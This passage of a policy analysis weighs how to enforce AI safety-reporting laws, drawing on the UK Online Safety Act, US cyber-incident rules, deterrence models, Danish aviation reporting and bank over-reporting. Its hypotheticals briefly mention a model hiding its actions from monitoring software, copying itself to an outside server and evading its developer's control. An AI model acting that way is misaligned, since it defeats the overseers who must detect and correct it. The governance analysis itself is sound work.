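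Informal testing would also be a problem, because no executive could swear that none of the company's researchers had ever seen anything alarming. If the certificate covered only logged tests, the law would need a separate penalty for deliberately keeping a test out of the log, because leaving one out would not make the certificate false.

A smaller problem is that companies certify their accounts on a fixed timetable, but a model can become dangerous between two reports. A quarterly certificate could confirm that the company had sent in all its urgent reports, but it could not replace those reports.

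### Britain's named managers

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates platforms such as social networks, search engines and pornography sites. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can send a company an information notice, which is a legally binding demand for information. It is a crime to ignore the notice, or to knowingly or recklessly answer it with materially false information. It is also a crime to destroy, alter or encrypt the requested information in order to keep it from Ofcom.

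The notice can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, that manager commits an offence if the company breaks one of these rules and she has "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. She has a defence if she did not know that the company had named her. When the company ignored the notice, she also has a defence if she had been a senior manager too briefly for anyone to have expected her to act.

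The company and the manager can only be fined for failing to give Ofcom information. Section 113 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* reserves prison sentences, of up to two years, for offences involving false, encrypted or destroyed information. The manager could go to prison without having lied herself, if a colleague knowingly sent Ofcom false figures and she had made no reasonable effort to check them. She would be punished for what amounts to carelessness, which is a much lower standard than the one prosecutors had to meet against Scrushy.

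Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal liability of senior managers under the Online Safety Bill* (2023) explains that most of the personal liability in the bill that became the act was for information offences of this kind. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs threatened to vote against their own government unless it also made managers criminally liable for failing to protect children. The government gave way, but the offence it added was narrower than the rebels wanted, applying only when a company, without reasonable excuse, disobeys an Ofcom decision that orders it to take particular steps to protect children. The maximum sentence is two years, and officers can be guilty along with the company if they agreed to the offence or caused it by neglect. Parliament, much like the FRONTIER Act's drafters in Congress, made prison a penalty for defying a specific order rather than for breaking the general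 duty.

### Fines instead of prosecutions

Section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out what must happen before a company can be prosecuted for ignoring an information notice. Ofcom must first tell the company that it has provisionally found a breach, then issue a final decision ordering it to comply by a certain date. Prosecution is possible only if the company misses that deadline. Even then, nobody can prosecute the company if Ofcom has already fined it for the same failure, or if a court has restricted its service because of it. A fine on the company also protects the named manager from prosecution over that failure.

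Ofcom has chosen to enforce the Online Safety Act with fines. When a member of the House of Lords asked how many prosecutions and fines there had been under the act, a minister replied in March 2026 that Ofcom had investigated 94 sites and issued eight fines to five providers. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), mentioned no prosecutions.

Ofcom's fines for ignoring its information requests have been small. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines Kick, threatens 4chan as OSA enforcement steadily dials up* reports that Ofcom fined Kick Online Entertainment, the company behind an adult site, £800,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer its questions. Ofcom added £200 a day until the company replied, for at most 60 days, which capped the total penalty for not answering at £42,000. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider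 £700,000 for missing age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. A company whose answer would reveal a serious breach might therefore be better off not answering.

The act allows much larger fines, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Shoosmiths' *Online Safety Act becomes law*. Ofcom's fines have been small because of its own choices and probably the size of the companies, so they are a poor guide to what a large AI developer would pay.

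Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, shows how little a fine achieves against a company with nothing to lose in the country that imposes it. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring information requests. In March 2026 it announced another £520,000 in fines, mostly for missing age checks, in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. 4chan refused to pay, and a lawyer for the company responded with an AI-generated cartoon of a hamster, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026).

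Other companies besides 4chan have refused to pay Ofcom's fines. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of eleven fines, according to a report by the political blog Guido Fawkes quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. 4chan's lawyer called this an admission that Ofcom cannot enforce the act in America, which goes further than the reported testimony. Prosecution would hardly have worked better, since Britain would have had to persuade the United States to extradite someone for failing to answer a letter from Ofcom.

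### A named manager at an AI company

If British law gave a regulator the same power over frontier developers, it could ask for every biological test result on a model since March and require the company to name the manager responsible for the reply. That would avoid the problem of diffuse responsibility that prosecutors faced at General Motors. The manager would have good reason to search the test logs, question each team in writing and keep copies of their answers.

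The leading American AI companies have staff and paying customers in Britain, so they could not ignore a British regulator as easily as 4chan can. Some of their managers could also be brought before a British court.

The Online Safety Act has a gap that an AI law should not copy. Section 110 covers only a manager whom the company names in its response to the notice. If the company ignores the notice, there is no named manager to prosecute. Prosecutors could try the general provision on officers who agreed to an offence or caused it by neglect, but they would again have to work out who was responsible. An AI law could require each developer to name the manager when it registers. In New York, the name could go in the disclosure statement, which already lists contact people.

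The company might also name someone who lacks the authority to do the job. A head of safety can ask the research director for his results but may not be able to make him hand them over. British law partly addresses this by requiring the company to name a manager who can reasonably be expected to ensure compliance, and a manager without that power could argue that she had taken every step she could. An AI law could add that anyone who deliberately withholds results from the named manager commits the offence.

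The lighter penalty for silence makes more sense when the regulator has asked for information. If Ofcom gets no reply, it knows that something is wrong and can act, whereas a false answer might mislead it for years. But when a law requires a developer to report a dangerous result without being asked, the regulator may not know that there was anything to report. Silence then hides the danger as well as a lie would, so a small fine is much harder to justify.

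### Asking before punishing

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers industries such as energy, health care and finance. It will require companies to report a serious cyberattack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the AI testing centre CAISI.

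The act does not punish a missed deadline directly. Suppose a hospital group's patient records turn up for sale online and CISA has received no report. Under the text on FindLaw, the agency can ask the group whether it was attacked. If it gets no adequate reply within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for the information. The director must make this decision personally and consider how hard it was to tell whether a reportable attack had occurred. If the group ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

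A company has a strong reason to answer the initial request, because the act treats its reply like a report made on time, with the same limits on how the government may use it. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, it can pass the information it obtains to prosecutors or another regulator. A company that missed the deadline by mistake can therefore still correct the error with few consequences, but it loses this protection if it delays until CISA issues a subpoena.

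CISA's proposed rule of 2024 would let the agency send a request when a report is incomplete as well as when none has arrived, and would normally require it to explain why it suspected a breach. In its first report, a company could answer some questions with "unknown at this time", provided it sent the facts once it learned them. It would have to keep the relevant records for two years after its last report. A company that refused to cooperate could also lose the right to bid for government contracts.

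Lying is punished much more severely. Mondaq's *Preparing for CIRCIA's Reporting Requirements and Avoiding Its Harsh Penalties* puts the maximum sentence for false statements at five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism.

Nobody yet knows whether this approach works. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), it sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11. Companies have no duty to report under the act until the rule takes effect. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027.

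Industry objections to the rule's scope and cost contributed to the delay. CISA had estimated that its draft would cover about 316,000 organisations. These objections would be much weaker against an AI version, which would cover perhaps a dozen organisations, all able to afford lawyers.

### The same steps for AI

An AI regulator with these powers could act on a press report, a tip from an employee or a complaint from a victim. If a developer's agents broke into another company's servers, the victim might well notice before the developer filed anything. The regulator would then question the developer directly, and the executives who hid their test report could stay silent only by defying a subpoena and then a judge's order.

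But the regulator has to suspect something before it can request information. Cyberattacks often leave traces outside the company, such as stolen records for sale or a website that stops working. A test of an unreleased model may leave none. AI legislators worry most about companies staying silent about such tests, but without a tip, the regulator would have no reason to send a request.

This approach could also be too slow. A developer could use all 72 hours, then challenge the subpoena and spend weeks in court while a dangerous model kept running. Such a delay may be tolerable when the government wants to understand an attack that is already over. An AI law would need a shorter deadline for imminent risks, and probably an emergency order that applied while the developer challenged the subpoena.

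A legislature could have the regulator put the same questions to every large developer on a fixed schedule, so that it would not need to suspect a developer before asking. The regulator might ask each quarter whether any test, including tests of unreleased models, had crossed a listed danger threshold, and require a named officer to sign the answer. A missing answer would be obvious immediately, as missing company accounts are now, and the regulator could begin with a request and a subpoena. An officer who knowingly answered "no" when the test log showed that a threshold had been crossed would have made a false statement that a prosecutor could take to a jury. However, "no" would be true if the company had never run the test.

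## Whether the threat of prosecution produces more and better reports

Nobody appears to have tested whether the threat of prosecution makes AI developers report more. The closest evidence comes from studies of polluters, banks and air traffic controllers. It suggests that inspections raise compliance more reliably than heavier punishment alone, and that people report their own mistakes more readily when nobody can use the report against them. Heavy penalties can also make reports less useful, because companies protect themselves by reporting everything.

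### What silence costs a company

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If hiding an incident is worth $10 million and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering it, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter the company from hiding it.

Suppose a large developer in 2026 has revenue of $60 billion a year, or about $1 million every nine minutes. Reporting a dangerous test result might force it to postpone a new model by a month and lose $250 million in profit. The table compares the $250 million it would keep by staying silent with three maximum penalties for hiding the result for 30 days.

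| Maximum penalty | Total after 30 days | Share of one month's revenue | Chance of paying at which silence stops being profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | 0.02% | None; silence pays even if discovery is certain |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.6% | None; silence pays even if discovery is certain |
| 3% of annual revenue, as in the EU | $1.8 billion | 36% | About 14% |

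Daily penalties become serious only if the company hides the result for a long time. A penalty of $1 million a day reaches $365 million after a year, and the company would then lose money on average by staying silent if its chance of having to pay were above about 68%.

The result is very different if an incident is merely embarrassing and reporting it would cost the company $200,000 in legal fees and bad publicity. A $1 million penalty is then enough to make reporting the less expensive choice once the chance of paying it passes 20%. A $1 million maximum may therefore deter late paperwork reasonably well but hardly deter a company from hiding a result that would delay a launch.

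This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and employees who resign in disgust, which could cost a developer far more than any penalty in the table. But most of those costs, like the penalties, depend on someone finding out.

### What prison changes

A prison term can change this calculation because the people who make the company's decisions also consider their own gains and losses. It adds no direct loss for the company itself. Suppose an executive's shares would lose $2 million if the launch slipped, and he would give up $20 million to avoid a year in prison. Staying silent would no longer benefit him if it carried a 10% chance of that sentence. A personal fine would not affect his decision if the company reimbursed him.

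However, the chance of prison is much lower than the chance of discovery. If the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the concealment, prosecutors then have a 25% chance of charging him, a jury has a 60% chance of convicting him and the judge has a 50% chance of sending him to prison, his overall chance of prison is 1.5%. On these invented figures, the threat is equivalent to a loss of only $300,000, much less than the $2 million he would lose by reporting. Many people would refuse to risk prison for any amount of money, and others would report simply because the law requires it. But an executive who weighs only expected gains and losses could still stay silent, even if the maximum sentence were long.

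In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In practice, better detection also gives the regulator the information it wanted. It reduces the gain from silence too, since a company can't protect its launch date for long by hiding a problem the regulator will soon discover. Longer sentences can reduce the chance of punishment, because prosecutors and juries may want stronger evidence before they send someone to prison for a decade.

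### Studies of corporate crime

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) combined existing research on how laws, punishments and regulation affect lawbreaking by companies and their staff. They found 265 eligible studies, though many did not report enough data to include in an average. They calculated 25 average effects, keeping different kinds of study separate. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four came from studies of punishment alone.

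The evidence that punishment improves companies' compliance was weak. Across ten results from studies that compared companies at one point in time, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation that small could easily have arisen by chance. In two results from studies that followed companies over time, more punishment went with slightly less compliance.

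Two years later, the same team published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), using 80 effects from 58 studies. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of approaches consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The team concluded that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element could make a substantial difference, and that a mixture of measures would probably work best.

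The reviews give little support to adding a prison term and changing nothing else, but they don't show that prison terms are useless. Their definition of corporate crime includes conduct that only civil or administrative law punishes, so their averages don't isolate the effect of prosecution. A combination of measures can also include punishment, and the threat of prosecution may be part of what makes an inspector's advice persuasive.

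The underlying studies also varied in quality, and Simpson and colleagues found that the less rigorous ones tended to report stronger deterrence. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a published reply to the 2016 analysis, praised the team's diligence but noted limits in most of the tests. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), the team later used its own data on corporate crime to argue that combining studies is problematic when researchers disagree about what they are measuring. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public policy, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' shorter one. It lists an update, planned in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020), as still under way.

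Even a flawless average across ordinary companies would be weak evidence of how frontier developers would respond. The 2014 review covered research available by the summer of 2012, before anyone had trained a frontier model. A fine that worries a small manufacturer might equal a few minutes of a large AI company's revenue. Lawmakers need to predict how perhaps a dozen unusual companies would react to a penalty that nobody has yet imposed on them.

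### What managers say they would do

Surveys can separate the effects of detection and punishment more clearly. In a vignette survey, researchers give managers short stories about someone breaking a rule and ask how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers vary details such as the risk of discovery to see which ones change the answers. This avoids a common problem with real enforcement data. Regulators punish the worst companies most often, so punishment can appear to be linked to more lawbreaking even if it reduces it.

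*An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) used this method with two groups of business managers and two kinds of environmental offence. According to the University of Maryland's summary, the managers responded most to credible legal sanctions, to the chance that people who mattered to them, including business associates, would find out, and to the consequences if they did.

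This is better evidence for criminal penalties than the reviews provide, because it suggests that managers take legal punishment seriously when they believe it will happen. But the managers were responding to hypothetical scenarios. A manager who says she would never hide a leak might act differently if reporting it meant explaining a missed launch to her board.

Data on real companies are less encouraging. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (2007) examined company records and found little evidence that punishment or cooperation deterred violations. Regulators inspected and punished the companies with the worst records more often, but this had little effect on whether they reoffended. One explanation is that the penalties were too small or too unlikely to deter companies. Another is that managers overestimate their own honesty when they answer surveys.

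The finding about business associates may apply especially to AI. Researchers at competing laboratories often know each other, and a safety lead who hid a dangerous result might struggle to find another job in the field. But a survey of ordinary managers cannot show whether fear of losing that standing would outweigh shares worth millions of dollars, or whether it would affect a founder who doesn't need another job.

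### Denmark's air traffic controllers

Until Denmark removed the threat of punishment in 2001, pilots and controllers who reported their own errors risked prosecution if they had broken aviation rules. They also risked publicity. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996.

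In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were not reporting incidents. Parliament took up the issue and unanimously changed the law the following year. Under the new system, which began in August 2001, the authorities cannot prosecute or discipline someone for an event that he reports within 72 hours. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a confidential report is an offence. An employer can still retrain a controller or take him off the job for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

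Denmark removed the punishment for most honest mistakes, but reporting is compulsory. A person who fails to report an incident can face a fine, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of legal immunity for reporters, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. This increase, often quoted as evidence for immunity, overstates the change because the new system also collected minor deviations and technical faults that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots already had a reporting system, and their reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive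 Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). A fair estimate of the improvement is therefore somewhere between three-quarters more reports and three times as many, which is still a large effect for a change in the law.

Reporting stayed at the higher level, with 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. When early reports suggested that aircraft might be entering runways without permission, the authority responded with a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. Recorded cases in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Christensen interpreted this as a gradual improvement in safety, which seems likely, though a fall in reported cases can also mean that people have stopped reporting them.

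It is hard to know how much of the increase came from immunity. Denmark also introduced confidentiality, and its air traffic service hired investigators, held briefings, let controllers report electronically and told them what it had done with their reports. Reports halved after 1997, when the risk of publicity increased, which suggests that confidentiality mattered a great deal. There was also no comparable group of Danish controllers still working under the old rules.

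Other evidence from aviation supports the same conclusion but is weaker. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, blamed poor incident reporting on the lack of such protection in most European countries. GAIN Working Group E found that New Zealand's regulator believed many people hesitated to report because the law there punished carelessness, and that the regulator wanted to limit the offence to recklessness. For a student thesis, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 European airline captains, who generally liked the idea of protecting honest reporters. Bjørn and Grønlykke nevertheless concluded that this approach had not yet increased reporting as much as it could. Changing the law alone evidently does not persuade everyone to report.

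Denmark's results apply better to an AI company's engineers than to the company itself. An air traffic controller who stayed silent was mostly protecting himself from punishment, so immunity removed much of his reason for silence. An engineer who accidentally gave a model access to the internet is in a similar position. But a company that hides a dangerous result may be protecting a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and immunity would not make up for losing that money.

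Air traffic controllers know that a pilot may report the same event. Under the Danish system, the pilot's report cannot incriminate a controller who also files one, so controllers have a strong reason to report promptly. When an AI company tests a model privately, there may be no outside witness, so its executives face less pressure to report first.

### Banks that report too much

Banks provide the best evidence that a penalty for silence can produce too many reports. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. They face fines for missing money laundering but no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed mathematically how this imbalance can make the reports useless.

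In his model, a bank monitors a transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then either files a short report or does nothing. The government sees whether the bank filed but not how suspicious the bank was. It investigates, and fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transfer was laundering.

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank flags 10,800 transfers, of which 900 are laundering and 9,900 are innocent. If it reports only those, one report in 12 identifies a real case. The government can then concentrate its investigators on the reported transfers and ignore most of the other 89,200, which include only 100 cases of laundering.

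A transfer the bank did not flag has a one-in-892 chance of being laundering. If the government would discover one in ten of those cases, the bank has a one-in-8,920 chance of a fine for not reporting the transfer. If a report costs $100 to file, the bank saves money by reporting every transfer once the fine exceeds $892,000. The government would then have 100,000 reports, of which one in 100 is a real case, the same rate it would find by choosing transfers at random.

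In general, a bank starts reporting everything when the fine exceeds c/(bI), where c is the cost of a report, b is the chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering, and I is the chance that the government discovers it. If the fine is too low, the bank has no reason to monitor its customers. Raising fines from zero therefore increases the number of successful prosecutions at first, but later reduces it. Takáts recommended moderate fines, protection for banks that report well, and possibly a fee for each report to discourage unnecessary ones.

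He then compared the model with American data. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of bank reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Criminal charges added to the pressure on banks. According to Takáts, the prosecution of AmSouth Bank in Mississippi worried other banks, which feared action from too many agencies at once. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

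These figures fit the model but don't prove it. The attacks of September 11, 2001, changed what investigators were looking for, and several other things could have reduced prosecutions. Prosecutions also began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fines for failing to report, although other penalties for laundering had already risen. The volume of money laundering may also have changed, but nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell.

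Italian evidence suggests that enforcement can produce more reports without making them worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential inspection data to compare how reporting changed at banks after an inspection with how it changed at other banks over the same period. This comparison helps to exclude causes that affected every bank. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action after the inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

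The Italian comparison is a better test than Takáts's national totals, but it measured the effects of inspections and their follow-up, not the threat of prison. Together, the two studies suggest that lawmakers should worry less about enforcement in general than about very large penalties for wrongly deciding not to report. A bank fined for not filing a report learns only that it should have filed one, but an inspector can explain what a useful report looks like.

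Unlike AI developers, banks mostly report on their customers. Takáts treats them as honest informants, so his model does not include banks that want to hide their own wrongdoing. A developer might send the regulator many doubtful results for the same reason that banks do, and still hide a result that would delay a launch. Neither study can show how a penalty would affect the decision to hide that result.

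### How an AI laboratory might respond

In Takáts's model, banks monitor for laundering because the government fines them for cases they should have caught, even if they weren't looking. Making it a crime to knowingly withhold a test result would give an AI developer no similar reason to test, because the developer could avoid the reporting duty by not running the test.

A laboratory team might plan to let a new model use 100 million tokens in a hacking test. A company lawyer points out that if the model succeeds, the company will have to report it within 30 days and managers could be prosecuted, and asks whether the team needs such a long run. The question sounds reasonable, so the team settles for 10 million tokens, and the model fails. The company truthfully reports that it found no dangerous ability. Outsiders might not notice the problem until a government tester runs the longer test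 and the model scores much higher.

Commercial pressure would limit how much testing developers drop. They need to know how well their models write software, and customers will discover many of the same abilities anyway. Developers have less commercial reason to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so those tests are probably the easiest to drop.

Lawyer-client confidentiality could also keep information about a bad result from spreading. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made for legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can't make a test score secret just by sending it to a lawyer. But the company may be able to withhold the lawyer's analysis, the engineers' written answers to the lawyer's questions, and some follow-up work that the lawyer commissions in anticipation of a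 lawsuit.

Suppose a safety lead finds that a model has started hiding its actions from monitoring software. Following a new company rule, she phones the legal department instead of posting the result where other teams can see it. A lawyer commissions more tests and tells her not to discuss them. Only three executives receive the memo explaining the problem, so the team training the next model repeats the mistake. The company might still report the incident on time, so a count of incident reports would not reveal the harm caused by the delay in telling its own teams.

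Asking a lawyer is not necessarily a way of hiding something, since the lawyer may tell reluctant managers that they have to report. None of the studies of punishment or reporting discussed here measured how often companies skip tests or use lawyers to hide information, so the size of these two effects can't be estimated from them.

The evidence for flooding is stronger, and AI could make flooding cheaper for developers than it is for banks. A developer could have one of its own models draft a notice every time an agent tried a forbidden command. In Takáts's formula, if a report costs 90% less to produce, the fine at which a company starts reporting everything is also 90% lower. A developer facing criminal charges for one wrong omission might send thousands of automated notices each quarter, and an office with ten staff could easily miss a notice that a model had copied itself to an outside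 server.

However, the regulator would have some advantages over FinCEN. In the model, a bank's report reveals only that a transfer is suspicious, but an AI developer can send test scores and logs and explain how worried its staff are. There are also few enough frontier developers that an official could call each one and ask which of its notices to read first.

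## Alternatives: larger civil penalties, stop orders and sanctions on individuals

A government does not need a criminal conviction to penalize an AI developer that fails to file a safety report. It can fine the company for each day the report is late, block the release of its next model, suspend a model already in use, or remove an executive. Most of these measures require less proof than a prosecution, and some can take effect within days. But most of them, like a prosecution, start only when someone outside the company suspects that a report is missing.

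### Penalties that grow

A daily penalty gives a developer that has already missed its deadline more reason to report quickly than a single fixed penalty does. The FRONTIER Act would impose up to $1 million a day for most reporting failures. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose up to $2 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), and the bill's $20 million maximum applies only to a company that defies an emergency order.

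Daily penalties also discourage developers from reporting an incident late. At $2 million a day, a developer that had hidden an incident for 200 days would owe $400 million if it confessed and nothing if nobody found out. A legislature could cap the total only for developers that come forward before the regulator asks.

Penalties can also grow with the size of the company. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that penalties for missing evaluations, safety plans and incident reports rise with repeated violations and with global annual revenue, but it gives no figures. Revenue is a poor measure of size for a laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much. If a company had $20 million in annual revenue and spent $3 billion a year on research, a penalty of 3% of revenue would be $600,000, while 3% of research spending would be $90 million. A law could use whichever figure is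 higher.

A regulator can ask a company to correct a failure before fining it. Under a bill on the environmental effects of data centres, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask an operator with a late report to correct the failure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the agency could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late, and the amount would depend on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. Six months might be reasonable for an annual environmental report, but it would be far too long for a notice that a model had escaped.

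American developers would have several ways to fight a large penalty, including claiming a right to a jury trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have that right when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, so a federal AI regulator that imposed large penalties without going to court would invite the same challenge. The FRONTIER Act avoids this challenge by having the Attorney General sue for penalties, which is slower.

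The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a man had tried to take abroad without declaring it, because his only crime was failing to report lawful money. A developer facing a $400 million penalty would cite that case. A court might still uphold the penalty, since hiding a lethal capability is far more serious, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies.

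### Ordering the company to file

A company can pay a penalty and still not hand over the report. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could require the company to hand it over. Under the U.S. House bill, the federal Attorney General could seek one, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. The developer could argue that the law didn't require the report or that it had already filed enough.

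If the developer lost and still refused, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it daily until it complied, and could also jail the responsible officer until the company filed. Courts treat this jailing as pressure rather than punishment because the officer can end it by obeying, so it requires no criminal conviction. A law with no criminal provisions can thus lead to an executive being jailed, but only after a judge has told her exactly what to do.

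That last condition also limits injunctions. Federal court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do. A judge can order a company to file the results of a particular hacking test, but an order to "report everything dangerous" would be too vague to enforce.

### No filing, no release

A release condition forbids a developer to launch a model until it has filed the required documents. The regulator doesn't have to prove a violation first, and the developer bears the cost of delay. For a company that would lose $250 million if a launch slipped by a month, the condition is a much stronger reason to file than a $1 million penalty. It works less well when an honest report would delay the launch as much as a missing one, because the company then has a reason to file a false report.

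The FRONTIER Act contains a mild version of a stop order. Like New York's law, it would forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The penalty would be $10,000 a day, which is ten times New York's but still only $3.65 million a year. The statement would contain no test results.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a stricter bill on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying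 out the NSA's recommendations. President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary reviews of this kind and ruled out mandatory licensing, but an act of Congress would override it.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its own deadline. This protects developers from a slow agency, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through without reading the filing. The countdown should start only once the filing is complete. Otherwise a developer could send a few pages with little detail and wait for the time to run out.

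Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could bar a developer from releasing more models until it had published any missing reports on those it already sold. This would avoid the queue, because the agency would need to act only against companies that had broken the rules. But the bar would cover only new releases, and the missing report may concern a model that millions of people are already using.

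European chemicals law has followed the principle of "no data, no market" since 2007. Companies must register most chemicals and provide safety information before making or selling them in quantity. The EU's chemicals agency has found important information missing from many of the files it checked. An official can quickly see that a company has filled in every box, but checking the answers takes much longer.

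Release conditions also do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. The executives in the earlier example, who locked a test report in a drawer, would not need anyone's permission because they released nothing.

### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover such internal models if the Secretary of Commerce considered the catastrophic risk imminent. An imminent catastrophic risk is roughly a present or impending danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip these steps, giving written reasons, if the danger were too close to wait.

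The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department must disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order ends seven days after the decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. A developer that requested a hearing immediately and got a decision on day 30 could restart the model on day 37, unless a final order had replaced the provisional one.

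A final order lasts 90 days and needs a full written finding. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A first provisional order and a first final order could together keep a model switched off for 135 days. The developer could ask a federal court in Washington to overturn the suspension only after the final order, and would have to show that the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Suing would not automatically pause the order. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

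A developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would cover modified versions and any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. It would be much less effective if the developer had already published the model's weights, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

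Failing to file a report is not a ground for an emergency order, and the department may lack the staff to find evidence of danger on its own. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would write the rules, license outside verifiers, review every incident report and advise on emergency orders.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to suspend a model to a federal judge and bar all federal agencies from making it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Its casualty and damage thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable"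 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

Requiring a judge's order protects a developer from a hasty or vindictive official, but judges have no technical staff and have to hear the evidence first. The delay may be short, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. Anthropic's framework mentions a compromise in which the government could act at once but would have to reverse its decision if a court did not uphold it within a set period. This seems better than either bill because it would stop a dangerous model immediately and still put the case before a judge within weeks, while the FRONTIER Act could make the developer wait 45 days.

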